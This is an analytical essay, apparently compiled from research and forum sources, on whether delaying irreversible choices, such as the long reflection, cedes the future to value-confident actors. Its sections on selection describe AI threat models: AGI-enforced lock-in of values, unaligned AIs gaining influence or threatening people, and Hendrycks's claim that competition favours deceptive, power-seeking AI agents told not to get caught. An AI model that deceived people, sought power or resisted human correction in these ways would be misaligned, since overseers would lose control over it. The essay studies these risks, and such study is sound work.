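# Does restraint by cautious actors hand the future to value-confident ones?

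## What is the argument that restraint defeats itself?

Several philosophers who write about humanity's long-term future, including Toby Ord and William MacAskill, think that people should put off irreversible choices, such as how to settle space or what kinds of minds to create, until they know more about what is worth wanting. The selection argument against this policy is that not everybody will wait, so cautious actors (people, groups or states willing to defer such choices) will lose power to value-confident actors, who are sure enough of their values to lock them in or take resources for them now. If so, restraint lets value-confident actors decide the future.

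Suppose two coalitions of countries each hold half of the world's wealth, weapons and computing power. The cautious coalition does not know what it wants the far future to look like, and decides to spend a century working that out before doing anything irreversible. The confident coalition believes in a doctrine and starts building the world it calls for. The selection argument gives reasons to expect that the cautious coalition will end the century with much less than half of the world's power, or none, and that its conclusions will then make no difference, however wise they are. Those reasons are needed because the cautious coalition would not lose merely by waiting, since it might spend the century getting rich.

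### What waiting is for

The case for waiting rests on option value, which is what an actor gains by keeping a choice open until it knows more. Suppose the cautious coalition can put all its resources into project A or project B and can never switch. One project is worth 100 and the other is worth nothing, and the coalition thinks there is a 60% chance that A is the valuable one. If it commits today, it picks A, with an expected value of 60. If a century of study would reveal the right choice, waiting is worth 100, so the option value is 40. If study would only make the coalition 80% sure of its pick, the option value falls to 20.

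The same numbers imply a limit on how much a coalition can lose while waiting before it would have done better to guess. If value rises in proportion to resources and the coalition expects to be certain after a century, that limit is 40% of its holdings.

The long reflection applies this reasoning to the whole species. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes a strategy in three phases, which the forum post *What is existential security* reproduces. Humanity first reaches existential security, a condition in which the risk of permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. It then holds the long reflection, and after that it sets about achieving its potential. In the passage that opens *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord describes the middle phase as a time to consider which vision of the future would best realise that potential. He told the Future of Life Institute, in its interview on *The Precipice*,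 that the point of looking far ahead is to see that "we can set some things aside for later". People this century only have to avoid the futures that are clearly among the worst, and can leave the nature of goodness to be worked out later.

MacAskill imagines the long reflection on a larger scale. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (Stocker, 2020) quotes him describing "10 billion people, debating and working on these issues for 10,000 years", a period he considers trivial for a civilisation that may last billions. His reason is that people have been confident and wrong about morality before. Aristotle, for example, was brilliant and morally serious, yet he defended slavery. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists proposed lengths from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to a million years, which MacAskill suggested in 2018. More recently, MacAskill has treated the long reflection as one version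 of a broader idea, "viatopia", in his writing for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Viatopia means any state of the world from which humanity is well placed to reach an excellent future.

All of these versions require a great deal of restraint from everyone at once. During MacAskill's ten thousand years, nobody sets out to claim other stars or commits civilisation to one design. The economist Robin Hanson objects that preventing irreversible change for so long would require very intrusive global coordination. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* discusses this dispute.

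### What waiting is meant to avoid

The aim is to avoid lock-in, at least until the thinking is done. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, define lock-in by what a very well-informed observer could predict. A feature of the long-run future is locked in at a particular time if that observer would be notably uncertain about it beforehand and much less uncertain afterwards, when far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability. Human extinction would count, as would a scattering of independent groups into space that made global coordination permanently infeasible. Finnveden and colleagues worry particularly about global value lock-in, after which every powerful actor holds values from a much smaller subset of the original range and is very unlikely to adopt any others.

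Ord defines lock-in as key aspects of civilisation becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid this definition because it requires deciding whose abilities count, which is awkward when the people in charge could change things but somebody has designed them not to want to. They admit that their own definition doesn't distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time and remains willing to think again. By that definition, a successful long reflection would also end in lock-in, and cautious actors object only to lock-in that comes before such reflection.

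No regime has yet achieved such permanence. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Regimes have fallen to foreign armies, rebellion, new technology and the deaths of their founders. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove each of those causes. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill groups the mechanisms into two kinds. Some give people more control over what comes after them. A dominant power could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, put it in command of robot police and soldiers, store copies in many places, and occasionally reload the original to check that the working versions had not drifted. Rulers could avoid death through medicine or by becoming digital minds. They could also choose the preferences of their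 successors. A dictatorship that did this would not need a secret police, because no one would want to rebel. And people could rewrite their own minds; a zealot, for example, might make himself incapable of doubt. The other mechanisms reduce disruption. Once a civilisation has invented nearly everything it can, new technology no longer upsets the order, and better forecasting prevents unforced errors. A global concentration of power removes outside rivals. Without one, defence dominance, in which holding something takes far fewer resources than seizing it, could freeze a division of power among several groups, with star systems as the extreme case.

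Nobody would need all of this at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can secure itself for only ten years, uses those years to secure another twenty, and uses those to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it likely that someone could already achieve it. Finnveden and his co-authors are more guarded. They claim that AGI-based institutions could pursue a chosen set of values for millions and plausibly trillions of years, but they are least sure whether designers could rule out every source of drift in the AI systems' values. They also leave mostly open how likely anyone is to try to lock in their values.

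### Three kinds of restraint

"Restraint" can mean several different policies here, and the selection argument often runs them together.

An actor can keep gaining power and resources while postponing the decision about their final use. Power and resources held this way are called flexible influence. Whether the delay puts the actor at a disadvantage depends largely on the strategy-stealing assumption, which says that a group can copy any strategy that a similarly sized group with other values uses to gain long-run influence. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people reauthorise them, say after twenty years. This is restraint of the same kind, because it delays final decisions without requiring anyone to give up resources.

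An actor can also put off acquiring power, by leaving asteroids unclaimed or slowing its AI development. The same essay recommends limits on grabbing resources beyond Earth and ways to slow an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical period of very rapid progress in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. These measures do mean forgoing factories, or at least the energy and chips they would have used.

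An actor can also refuse certain means of getting power. In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) gives the example of an agent that will not lie, cheat or steal, competing against a rival that will. He adds that the most competitive strategy might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which only one side counts as a loss. Such scruples have little to do with uncertainty, since a group that is sure of its values may still refuse to lie for them.

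The long reflection, as MacAskill describes it, defers both acquiring power and using it. The cautious coalition in the opening example might defer only its use, and arm itself heavily while its philosophers debate. Evidence that disarmed states get invaded would be relevant to the first plan but hardly at all to the second, so it helps to ask which policy the losing side followed in any given case.

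### The argument, premise by premise

Stocker argues that the long reflection would defeat itself. Suppose a group believes that the reward for exploring the galaxy first outweighs the safety it would gain by waiting for the reflection to finish. It is then selfishly rational for that group to break the reflection, much as it may have been rational for the Allies to build nuclear weapons, despite the danger, to deny them to the Axis. Every other group can work this out too. The likelier it is that someone will break the reflection, the less anyone can expect to gain by keeping to it, and the more attractive it becomes to break it first. Stocker concludes that all parties would put the chance of completing the reflection at zero.

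His culprits are selfish, but the general argument does not need them to be. Sincere conviction does just as well. In full, it runs:

1. Some actors will not wait.
2. Waiting costs relative power.
3. Lost power cannot be recovered.
4. No agreement or defence prevents this.
5. The resulting future is much worse than one that people would have reached by deliberation.

Forethought supports premise 1 with historical examples. Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars killed about 200,000 people to end a heresy, and Stalin and Pol Pot purged their own parties. MacAskill thinks such attempts to entrench power or doctrine are so common that people will probably try again once the tools are better. Almost any set of values also gives people a motive to try, since staying in power helps them protect whatever they care about.

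A small disadvantage is enough for premise 2, provided it lasts. In the invented example, if the confident coalition's resources grow by 3% a year and the cautious coalition's by 2%, the cautious coalition's share of the total falls from half to about 27% after a century. If its final share is what matters, it has lost about 45% of what it started with. That is more than the 40% that certainty was worth to it, so it should have committed at the outset (assuming that committing would have preserved its half). If the confident coalition's resources grew by 2.5% instead, the cautious coalition would still hold about 38%, and waiting would still be the better choice.

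MacAskill expects much larger gaps. He thinks an intelligence explosion would bring superexponential growth, in which the growth rate rises over time, so a slight lead could soon become decisive. A country or company that used a temporary lead to seize the solar system's unowned resources could gain access to roughly a billion times the energy that Earth receives from sunlight. Carlsmith suggests that less reflective agents may also compete better, even while making mistakes by their own standards, because they never stop to ask whether their strategy causes suffering that they would mind on reflection.

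Premise 3 is that cautious actors could not win back the influence they lose, which makes the loss more serious. Defeated countries have sometimes recovered, but the premise depends on mechanisms of lock-in that would prevent this. If a ruler never died and had loyal AI enforcers, the losers would have no succession crisis to exploit and no disaffected army to recruit.

Premise 4 rules out two escapes, bargaining and holding out. Bargaining faces a commitment problem, in which parties would gain from a deal but cannot trust each other to keep it. In Forethought's AI example, if the United States slows down, China could speed up and hope to leap ahead before anyone notices. MacAskill also sees grounds for hope, since leaders on both sides would probably prefer a slower pace and would face the same choice repeatedly. Carlsmith describes an opponent with whom even perfect trust would not help.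 Two sides in an arms race can usually trade because both want to spend less on weapons, but a power maximiser, an agent that values growth and resources for their own sake, likes the race. It would burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, and the other side has nothing to offer it in exchange for stopping. Holding out fails if attacking takes fewer resources than defending, or if the rival can outgrow everyone else.

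The last premise is about value. MacAskill fears that the people most likely to become global dictators would be unusually sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, and that no one could make them hear an opposing argument. Carlsmith worries that even without such people, unrestrained competition might strip away leisure, concern for the weak and perhaps consciousness, wherever these are inefficient. He thinks it is an open question, though, how much of these things would survive among intelligent power maximisers.

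### What people infer from it

One conclusion is that restraint is futile. Waiting has option value only if an actor can still choose once it learns the answer, and a coalition that waits and loses to a rival cannot use what it has learned. Stocker adds that maintaining the pause would require authoritarian institutions able to stop people from acting in their own interest. Creating those institutions would itself be one of the major choices that the long reflection was supposed to examine.

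The other conclusion is that the cautious should act first. This would be preventive action, which means seizing power now because a rival is expected to be stronger later, whether or not it is about to attack. The cautious need not impose a doctrine once they have won. Finnveden and colleagues observe that a group deeply unsure of its values might still want to create stable conditions for other people's deliberation. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill writes that failing to lock in one's values might seem "morally reckless" because a fascist regime could take over later. He offers this as an explanation of why people will try to entrench themselves, and his own advice is mostly to keep options open. He also points out that a fascist could reason the same way about communism or liberal democracy. Rivals will see any group that accepts this reasoning as another actor that will not wait.

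## When does selection favour less cautious groups?

The premise that waiting reduces an actor's relative power draws on a more general idea about competition. If some societies or firms sacrifice everything else to growth and strength and others do not, those that do should end up with most of the world. Writers have applied this idea to war, markets and AI. They disagree about what selection favours and how fast it works, so their work supports the selection argument to different degrees.

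### From tribes to AI systems

The American writer Andrew Schmookler, in *The Parable of the Tribes*, imagines several tribes living within reach of one another. They can all live in peace if they all choose it. But if one wants conquest, it might wipe out one neighbour, taking its land, and subjugate another. A third might flee to some remote and undesirable place, leaving its homeland to the aggressor. A fourth might hold off the aggressor, but only by adopting whatever weapons or organisation made the aggressor strong. Schmookler calls these outcomes destruction, absorption, withdrawal and imitation. The ways of power spread in all four, because "anyone can impose upon all the necessity for power".

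Imitation differs from the others in that the tribe keeps its land and independence but loses its way of life. That is a severe loss for people who valued living without an army, but a much smaller one for a cautious actor that defers only the use of its power.

Schmookler partly supports this distinction. He compares societies to the British moths that turned darker over generations as coal dust blackened their surroundings and predators ate the pale ones. Dark colouring did not become central to how the moths flew or reproduced, and a society can similarly become powerful without making power its main goal. Unlike moths, people can also foresee the danger, and Schmookler points out that they arm themselves in advance. But he thinks selection eventually favours societies that want more power than their material needs require. If he is right, actors who treat power only as a means are at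 a disadvantage even when they are well armed.

The blogger Scott Alexander applied the idea well beyond war in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* describes the essay's examples as races to the bottom. In one of them, rats reach an island full of food and spend their spare time making art. They multiply until food is scarce. A sect that gives up art to forage then loses slightly fewer members in each generation, until no artists are left, even though nobody attacked them.

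Alexander thinks that spare resources, physical limits, coordination, and the need of firms and politicians to please the public have all slowed this process. He expects technology to weaken most of these constraints. For instance, a coffee plantation must offer wages that attract pickers until it can buy robots. In the worst case, which he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, competition would eventually eliminate consciousness. A community that tried to isolate itself would have to join the competition, lose it, or spend more and more on staying isolated. Alexander's own solution is a single power, friendly to human values, that ends the competition for good, which would require somebody to win it first.

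Hendrycks (2023) applied the idea to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, arguing that companies and armies would adopt whichever AI agents best helped them beat their rivals. He expected those agents to be deceptive and power-seeking, with few scruples. If one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent may hardly ever break the law, but it will do better overall because it can break the law when that helps. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument, using "selfish" for any trait that expands AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors has behaved selfishly.

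Hendrycks's scenario, which he called speculative, is mainly about humans losing control to AI. It includes a version of the selection argument, since he expected companies and countries that handed decisions to AI to outcompete those that resisted. The scenario also depends on weak enforcement, because being willing to break the law brings very little advantage if regulators catch most offences and the fines exceed the profits. Hendrycks proposed countering the competitive pressure with institutions that reward cooperation and constraints on AI agents.

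### How fast the balance shifts

None of these stories gives a rate, and the rate matters a great deal to someone who proposes waiting a century. The simple model below gives one, using numbers invented for illustration.

Let C be the resources of a cautious group and V those of a value-confident group, growing at constant rates c and v. The cautious group's odds are C divided by V, so they are 9 when it holds 90% of the total and 1 when it holds half. If V grows faster, the logarithm of these odds falls at a steady rate equal to the growth gap, s = v − c. In terms of the cautious group's share of the total, p, the same rule is the replicator equation for two groups:

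dp/dt = −s · p(1 − p)

A cautious group that starts with 90% has nine times as much as everyone else. The natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so the group falls to half after about 2.2/s years. That takes about 110 years if the gap, s, is 2 percentage points a year, and about 11 years if it is 20 points.

| Growth gap (points a year) | Years for a 90% share to fall to 50% | Share after two years, starting from 50% |
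|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 | 49.0% |
| 5 | 44 | 47.5% |
| 10 | 22 | 45.0% |
| 20 | 11 | 40.1% |

The last column shows the effect of a short delay. If an actor pauses for two years while an equally large rival grows 10 points a year faster, its share falls to 45%, which is a real loss but leaves it a major power. Over a ten-thousand-year reflection, however, almost any persistent gap in growth rates would reduce the cautious share to practically nothing.

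The equation also implies that a confident minority can look harmless for generations, because the share changes slowly when one group is tiny and fastest when the groups are evenly matched. At a gap of 2 percentage points, a group that starts with 1% of the world's resources takes about 120 years to reach 10%, and 110 more to reach half. Schmookler similarly says that weaker societies may survive alongside stronger ones for centuries before the difference in strength has a visible effect.

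### What has to stay true

Selection can favour less cautious groups only if groups differ in something that affects growth. Schmookler thinks that early societies differed too little for selection among them to matter much, and that it became important once civilisation allowed more variety. In Hendrycks's optimistic scenario, there is little variety among AIs because a single well-intentioned laboratory sells its AI so cheaply that nobody develops a competitor. Nearly all advanced AI then reflects the intentions of that laboratory's researchers.

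The groups must also pass on their values. A movement whose couples have eight children each but lose four in five of them to the outside world keeps 1.6 per couple, and shrinks. Defection can protect the cautious even when it is much rarer than that. Suppose that the confident group grows 2 points a year faster, but that each year 0.5% of its people and resources go over to the cautious side. The replicator equation then gains a term for the defectors:

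dp/dt = d(1 − p) − s · p(1 − p)

Here d is the defection rate. The share stops changing when p equals d/s, which in this case is 25%, so the cautious group never disappears. If the defection rate is at least as high as the growth gap, the cautious group eventually takes over, even though its rival grows faster. Defections from the cautious group to its rival would weaken the cautious group's position.

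The growth gap also has to persist. Suppose a confident country grows 10 percentage points a year faster by skipping safety tests, until an accident forces it to adopt them after five years. An even split will have become about 38% to 62%. The split then stays there if both sides grow equally fast, and the cautious side can regain its share if it grows faster for a while. Under superexponential growth, though, even a temporary lead could keep widening.

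The gap may also change as one side grows. In nature, when a species becomes very successful, others often come to specialise in exploiting or resisting it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and it is one reason the oceans contain many kinds of plankton rather than a single dominant kind. States can similarly form a coalition against one that is about to dominate. When success provokes resistance in this way, several groups may coexist stably, and the simple equation will overstate what the cautious stand to lose.

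Lastly, the contest has to go on long enough for the gap to add up. The damage depends on the size of the gap multiplied by how long it lasts, so a gap of 2 points for ten years does as much as a gap of 20 points for one year.

### Short contests with permanent prizes

This last condition often makes brief restraint fairly safe, except in a contest whose winner gets something that nobody can take back.

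The two-year delay leaves a cautious actor with 45% of the resources. If the two sides then divide some new territory in proportion to their resources, the cautious actor receives a tenth less than it would have without the delay. The effect is larger if they fight over the territory once and the winner keeps all of it forever. If a modest advantage usually decides such fights, so that the odds of winning equal the ratio of resources raised to the fifth power, the delay lowers the cautious actor's chance of winning from 50% to about 27%. If the larger side always wins, the cautious actor has no chance, and this would be true even if the gap were only half a percentage point.

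A gap in power that would take a century to matter in ordinary competition can be decisive if it opens just before a permanent settlement. The argument therefore depends on both the premise about relative power and the premise about permanent loss. Without a permanent settlement, cautious groups can stop waiting and try to catch up once they notice that they are falling behind.

A short contest can also favour cautious actors if they start with a large lead. A coalition with 90% of the world's resources would still have 88% after a two-year delay at a 10-point gap, and would be almost certain to win under the same fifth-power rule. It would do better to settle the contest then than to compete for another half-century. A cautious actor is in most danger if it is roughly level with its rival when the prize comes within reach.

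### Will values still affect who wins?

The model takes the growth gap as given, but an actor's values may not affect its growth. If the strategy-stealing assumption holds, an actor that finds art, leisure or moral inquiry slowing it down can copy its most ruthless competitor and use the resources it gains for those pursuits later. If every serious competitor did this, selection would no longer favour any particular set of values, and whoever held power at that point could keep it, whatever their values.

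Critics of this view answer that actors who postpone spending on their values have to make sure that their successors, whether children, colonies or redesigned AI systems, will still share their aims when the time comes to spend. An actor that is happy for almost any successor to have power can skip these checks, so it can experiment with new designs and send out copies of itself without worrying much about what they turn into. Countries have often lost control of their colonies, yet some of those colonies became very influential and carried on much of the parent country's culture.

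If this is right, it counts against value-confident actors as well as cautious ones. A regime that wants its doctrine preserved word for word must check a great deal in each new generation. A cautious actor can accept a wider range of successors, but it must make sure that none of them locks in an answer too soon, which may be equally hard. Competition might favour a power maximiser over both, because a power maximiser has no doctrine to preserve and no decision to keep open.

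The usual response is that machines could make the checking easy by inspecting one another's internals and copying their goals exactly, as in the AI-run institutions that Finnveden and colleagues describe. But it is far from clear that keeping one component of an AI system fixed would keep the system's behaviour fixed while everything around that component changed. Even under a single world power, factions could compete and distant colonies might escape its control. Nobody has shown that values will become completely independent of competition, or that this is impossible.

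### Does competition produce cooperation?

In a recent exchange among AI researchers, optimists argued that competition could produce values we recognise. They point out that humans evolved under harsh competition and developed affection, loyalty and a sense of fairness. These traits helped groups work together and defeat rivals who fought among themselves. Groups also needed to stop members from exploiting one another, and moral rules such as the ban on theft did this without anyone having to work out the consequences each time. The optimists expect societies of AI systems to face similar problems and perhaps find similar solutions.

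Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* defends niceness on different grounds. Alexander's pessimism seems to assume that everyone is completely selfish, and Nintil argues that niceness can win if people are, say, only 95% selfish. A little unselfishness could plausibly help a lot inside a community, where a few people willing to shun cheats, even to their own disadvantage, can stop everyone else from gaining by cheating. It would help less against a hostile outside power that did not care about being shunned.

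Sceptics accept that cooperation often wins, but doubt that it brings the rest of human morality with it. Someone who cooperates because it benefits them will betray an ally once it no longer does, whereas a friend might stay loyal. Humans needed rules and consciences partly because they could rarely calculate the best moment for betrayal, but AI systems might be able to calculate it every time. And even if machines kept their contracts, a world of them would have no value in itself if none of them could experience anything.

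The optimists concede that competition does not reliably produce goodness, and that the resulting cooperation might leave humans out. Cooperation depends largely on power being fairly evenly spread, since an agent stronger than everyone else combined has little need of allies. People cooperate extensively with one another, but their treatment of other animals shows how little this may help those too weak to bargain. A cautious actor that hopes to benefit from cooperation therefore has a reason to stay strong enough to be worth cooperating with.

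## Does postponing a decision cost power?

A cautious actor can answer the selection argument by gaining power while it deliberates. It can build the factories and train the AI systems now, and decide what they are for once it knows more. A pension fund earns no less because its members haven't decided how to spend their retirement. If civilisations work the same way, a coalition could reflect for a century and lose nothing by it. The premise that waiting reduces relative power would then be false for anyone who postpones only the use of power.

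### The strategy-stealing assumption

The best-known version of this reply is *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He imagines a world in which humans control 99% of resources and an unaligned AI, whose goals differ from what people want, controls 1%. He asks whether humans can expect at least 99% of the universe's resources to end up serving human purposes. He assumes that a similarly sized group of humans could match any strategy the AI used and gain as much flexible influence. On this assumption, the AI gets no advantage from knowing what it wants (paperclips, in the standard example) when humans don't know what they want.

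The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In certain symmetric two-player games, the second player can't have a guaranteed win, because the first player could make a harmless opening move and then follow the same winning plan. The first player doesn't need to watch the opponent to do this. Christiano likewise explains that the humans' AI would find its plan using whatever procedure the rival used. If that procedure leads to buying chip factories, both sides try to buy them, and each keeps its own profits.

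The 99% figure rests on a theorem in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a unit-sum game, the players divide a fixed total. Taylor also assumes that the game is symmetric, meaning that a player's share depends on what everyone does and not on who that player is. For any whole number k greater than 1, a coalition of at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k if it knows the other side's strategy.

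To prove this, suppose there are 100 players, one AI and 99 humans. Each human independently picks a move at random, using the same probabilities as the AI. All 100 players are then in the same position, so each can expect a hundredth of the total, and the humans together can expect 99 hundredths. If the minority has several members who coordinate, the majority splits into groups of the same size, and each group coordinates internally in the same way. The groups don't have to coordinate with one another, which Taylor considers important because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

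The theorem guarantees nothing to minorities. Taylor describes a game in which everyone names one of k options and the players who named the most popular option share the whole prize. A coalition with 51% of the players can agree on an option chosen at random. Each outsider then has only a 1 in k chance of naming it, so if k is a thousand, the coalition takes nearly everything. A cautious coalition with 90% of the world's power should therefore find the symmetry argument much more reassuring than one with 30%.

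Even a majority can get less than its proportional share. Suppose five players each choose red or blue, and everyone in the larger group pays a dollar into a pot that the smaller group divides. If two players form an alliance and always choose different colours, the other three lose money as a group whatever they do. When the payoffs are converted into shares of a fixed total, those three, who are 60% of the players, get at most half, which is all that Taylor's theorem guarantees them.

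Copying a rival is also difficult in practice because the best move depends on a player's circumstances. A landlocked country, for example, cannot copy a naval power's moves. Taylor suggests treating each "move" as a general method for turning one's circumstances into resources, but admits that it isn't obvious how to work out such a method from a rival's behaviour. Real contests are also rarely unit-sum, since a war can destroy what both sides are fighting over, and this can help whichever side minds the destruction less.

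Christiano thinks, without claiming a proof, that the long-run outcome depends mainly on how much influence different preferences have, and that most ways of gaining influence, such as acquiring money, work for almost any preferences. He admits one large exception, which is that a group can gain by helping people who share its values, and a rival can copy this only if its own values are at least as common. He concludes that his assumption about gaining influence isn't really true but is "a good enough approximation that we can basically act as if it's true".

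Readers of the essay were more doubtful. Of the 23 who recorded a probability for that verdict, only four put it above 50%, and the median was 28%. The group was small and self-selected, but several members work on these questions. Writers who cite the assumption as an established result claim more than its author did.

### Where caution is a handicap

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. The most important, in his view, is that people may learn to build powerful AI before they learn to give it the goals they want. If every sufficiently smart AI wanted to make paperclips, building one would be disastrous for everyone except people who wanted paperclips. A milder version seems more likely, in which it is easier to train an AI to pursue something measurable than to keep its owners' options open. That would hurt cautious actors, but it wouldn't necessarily help value-confident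 ones, because goals such as restoring the nation's honour are also hard to measure.

Some of the other failures arise because a cautious actor's values are not yet written down. An instruction to do whatever certain people eventually decide is useful only while those people are alive to decide. Christiano points out that an AI that cared only about paperclips could exploit this by threatening to release an engineered plague or by wrecking the ecosystems that humans need. Machines have weaknesses too, such as depending on complicated infrastructure. As a last resort, people could go into cold storage and have their AI revive them later. He thinks this would work, that most people would hate it, and that it almost certainly won't be necessary. A regime that had already trained its doctrine into its AI systems would have less need to keep its leaders alive.

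A rival may not need to kill the people who are deciding if it can change their minds. Those people could protect themselves by refusing to talk to outsiders, but talking to others is much of how they are supposed to work out what they want. Some ideologies may also be easier to spread than others. Christiano's example is the aim of maximising the complexity of the universe, which might win converts more easily than a subtle set of values. A group with a catchy creed can grow by preaching it, which a group still working out its values cannot do. Christiano ranks this asymmetric persuasion as more important than fragility because it matters even before anyone has powerful AI. He has mixed feelings about how bad it is, since he would endorse some of the ways arguments change people's minds. But he would not be reassured if a computer had found the winning argument by searching through every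 possible one.

Uncertainty can also make alliances harder. Two groups that know exactly what they want can agree on an explicit compromise and then act as one. Groups that don't know must set up institutions to govern whatever they gain together, perhaps for a very long time. Christiano doesn't expect this to be a big problem. The uncertain groups could divide the proceeds equally and argue about their use later, or hold a lottery for control, agreeing beforehand how the winner must behave. He accepts that a large group of humans with shared, explicit values might coordinate better than everyone else, but thinks this is relatively unlikely to be a major force in the world. Anyone persuaded by the selection argument will probably disagree, since such a group is what they mean by a value-confident actor.

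A reckless rival can use options that a careful actor won't, such as a productive technology that might destroy the world. Christiano thinks this "isn't a big deal", because humanity is much more likely to go extinct through a deliberate attempt than by accident. He adds that this depends on the technology of the time and that he could easily be wrong even today. His reason also applies only to extinction. A company that rushes an untested system into use risks a smaller disaster, and if nothing goes wrong, it keeps the market it won.

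The last item on the list is that people want other things besides influence over the far future. Suppose an AI with 1 of the world's 100 units of resources invests all of it in long-run influence, while humans invest a tenth of their 99. The AI then supplies 1 of the 10.9 units invested, and could end up with about 9% of the influence. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage, which the majority might even reverse by taxing savers. He sees more of a problem in strong scruples about how to get resources, because a rival without them can gain an advantage. This probably breaks the assumption unless the majority can agree to "crush anyone unscrupulous". He mostly expects the effect to be small, because what people want in the short term is largely compatible with getting rich and defending themselves, but he isn't confident.

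Whether a handicap is a one-time or continuing loss matters greatly over a long wait. In the earlier example of two equal coalitions, growing one percentage point a year more slowly left the cautious side with about 27% of total resources after a century. If it instead spent 5% of its resources on bunkers and safeguards at the start, and both sides then grew at the same rate, its share would drop to 48.7% and stay there. Keeping people safe and consulting them seems to require continuing spending, but that spending need not rise in step with the economy. If ten billion people can live well on a fixed budget, that budget becomes a shrinking fraction of what their machines produce as the economy grows.

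### Can people supervise a strategy they don't understand?

Wei Dai, who has written about these problems for years on the forum LessWrong, raised a different objection in comments on Christiano's essay. Christiano wants AI that is corrigible, which means it lets people correct it and stay in control. Dai argues that people make mistakes and cannot follow very complicated plans, and that an AI that respects their mistakes will do worse than one that simply pursues the best plan. He compares this to playing chess against a superhuman machine. He might realise that his opponent was taking up better positions, but his only remedy would be to let a machine of his own, playing directly to win, choose every move.

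Christiano replies that a user does not need to give the AI detailed orders, such as to start a car company because cars are profitable. The user can tell it to acquire flexible influence that they can direct later. If the user thinks the resources a rival is collecting will be more useful than those their own AI is collecting, the AI would serve the user better by collecting the same resources as the rival, even if the user could never have thought of the plan.

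This reply answers much of the chess example, because it lets the AI choose the moves. But a chess program needs to know only the rules of the game, whereas an AI that gathers power for somebody must also leave that person in charge of it. The cautious actor must be able to tell whether it is still in charge, even when it can't understand what the AI is doing. That is a large part of the alignment problem, which Christiano already considers the most likely reason the assumption would fail.

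Dai also thinks that Christiano is too relaxed about one-time losses. If people invest far less in the long run than they would have wanted on reflection, they might lose much of the universe's potential value through even a single loss. Christiano agrees that people may neglect the future, and he particularly worries that they will hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

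### Deliberating while machines compete

If strategy-stealing works well enough, it suggests a way to hold something like the long reflection without halting everything else. Christiano proposes this in *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, where deliberation means people thinking, learning and settling their disagreements. Competition includes making money and fighting wars, and it pushes people to become whatever wins. Two rivals, Alice and Bob, could agree to stop competing until they have worked out what they want. Christiano calls that "a tall order", because they would have to halt all fighting and every kind of economic development that might give one of them an advantage later.

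He suggests that they go on competing but keep the competition from affecting their conclusions. People can already do this to a small extent by fighting first and thinking afterwards, but years of fighting change them. Aligned AI could separate the two much more fully. While Alice and Bob talked, their AI systems would earn money, protect them and fight if necessary. Once either had a clearer idea of what they wanted, they would tell their AI how to use the resources it had gathered. Before long, Alice and Bob would themselves contribute so little to the competition that they would lose almost nothing by ignoring it.

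Christiano imagines the people in this picture living fairly ordinary lives. They might cure diseases and end hunger, but they would still raise children and argue about philosophy, and they would alter their own minds slowly even if they had the technology to change much faster. In the comments on the essay, he suggests that this might last ten years or more, perhaps up to a generation, but admits that even that much time may be unrealistic.

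Christiano has several doubts about the plan. One is that persuasion is part of both deliberation and competition. Alice learns from Bob by talking to him, but he can use the conversation to manipulate her, and each has a reason to become smarter quickly to out-argue the other. They could deliberate separately for a long time, but then they wouldn't learn from each other, and either might have turned hostile by the time they met again. Christiano expects separating deliberation from competition to be messy and doesn't think it can be done completely.

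The balance of power may also shift while they talk. At first, neither knows who will come out ahead, so both would gladly promise to treat the loser with respect. But machines compete faster than people negotiate. By the time Alice and Bob are ready to make a deal, one of them may be vastly more powerful and have no reason to agree to it. Christiano suggests a minimal early agreement, under which both avoid finding out who is winning until they have settled the terms. He calls such ideas "pretty weird" and says that he has no real answer. So even when postponing a decision doesn't reduce an actor's power on average, it may still be risky.

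His remaining doubt about decoupling is that competition corrects mistakes. If Alice never bothers to think about what she wants, or Bob's community believes absurd things, they would normally lose out to people who think more clearly. In a perfectly decoupled world, both would keep their full share and might spend it on something that nobody really likes. Dai suspects that modern standards of reasoning spread from the European Enlightenment largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to catch up in living standards. Without that pressure, he thinks, societies can drift into worse habits of thought, and nobody knows how to stop them. He guesses that the future will lose well over half of its potential value to bad deliberation.

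Christiano guesses about 20%. He attributes half of that to errors that the wisest people alive could avoid, and thinks competition might prevent perhaps half of those, saving about 5% of the future's value. Neither man has much evidence for his number. Christiano says he sees little empirical support for permanent decline, and Dai replies that such evidence would be hard to find because nobody can see the far future. But the dispute matters for the selection argument, because the more a group needs rivals to help it avoid errors, the less it will learn from a long period of reflection sheltered from competition. Christiano thinks the main danger is that people will lock in a poor view before they can reconsider it, so he would restrict some of the binding commitments that AI could make possible.

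### Values that are bad at competing

Carlsmith's 2025 talk starts roughly where this proposal ends. He expects AI systems to outcompete humans at almost every kind of work, but he distinguishes the worker from the values that direct the work. Parents who hire a security guard to protect their children are still acting on their own values. Similarly, human values could remain competitive even if human workers do not. He then supposes that people can direct AI toward any goal, and asks whether good values would still be at a disadvantage because of their content.

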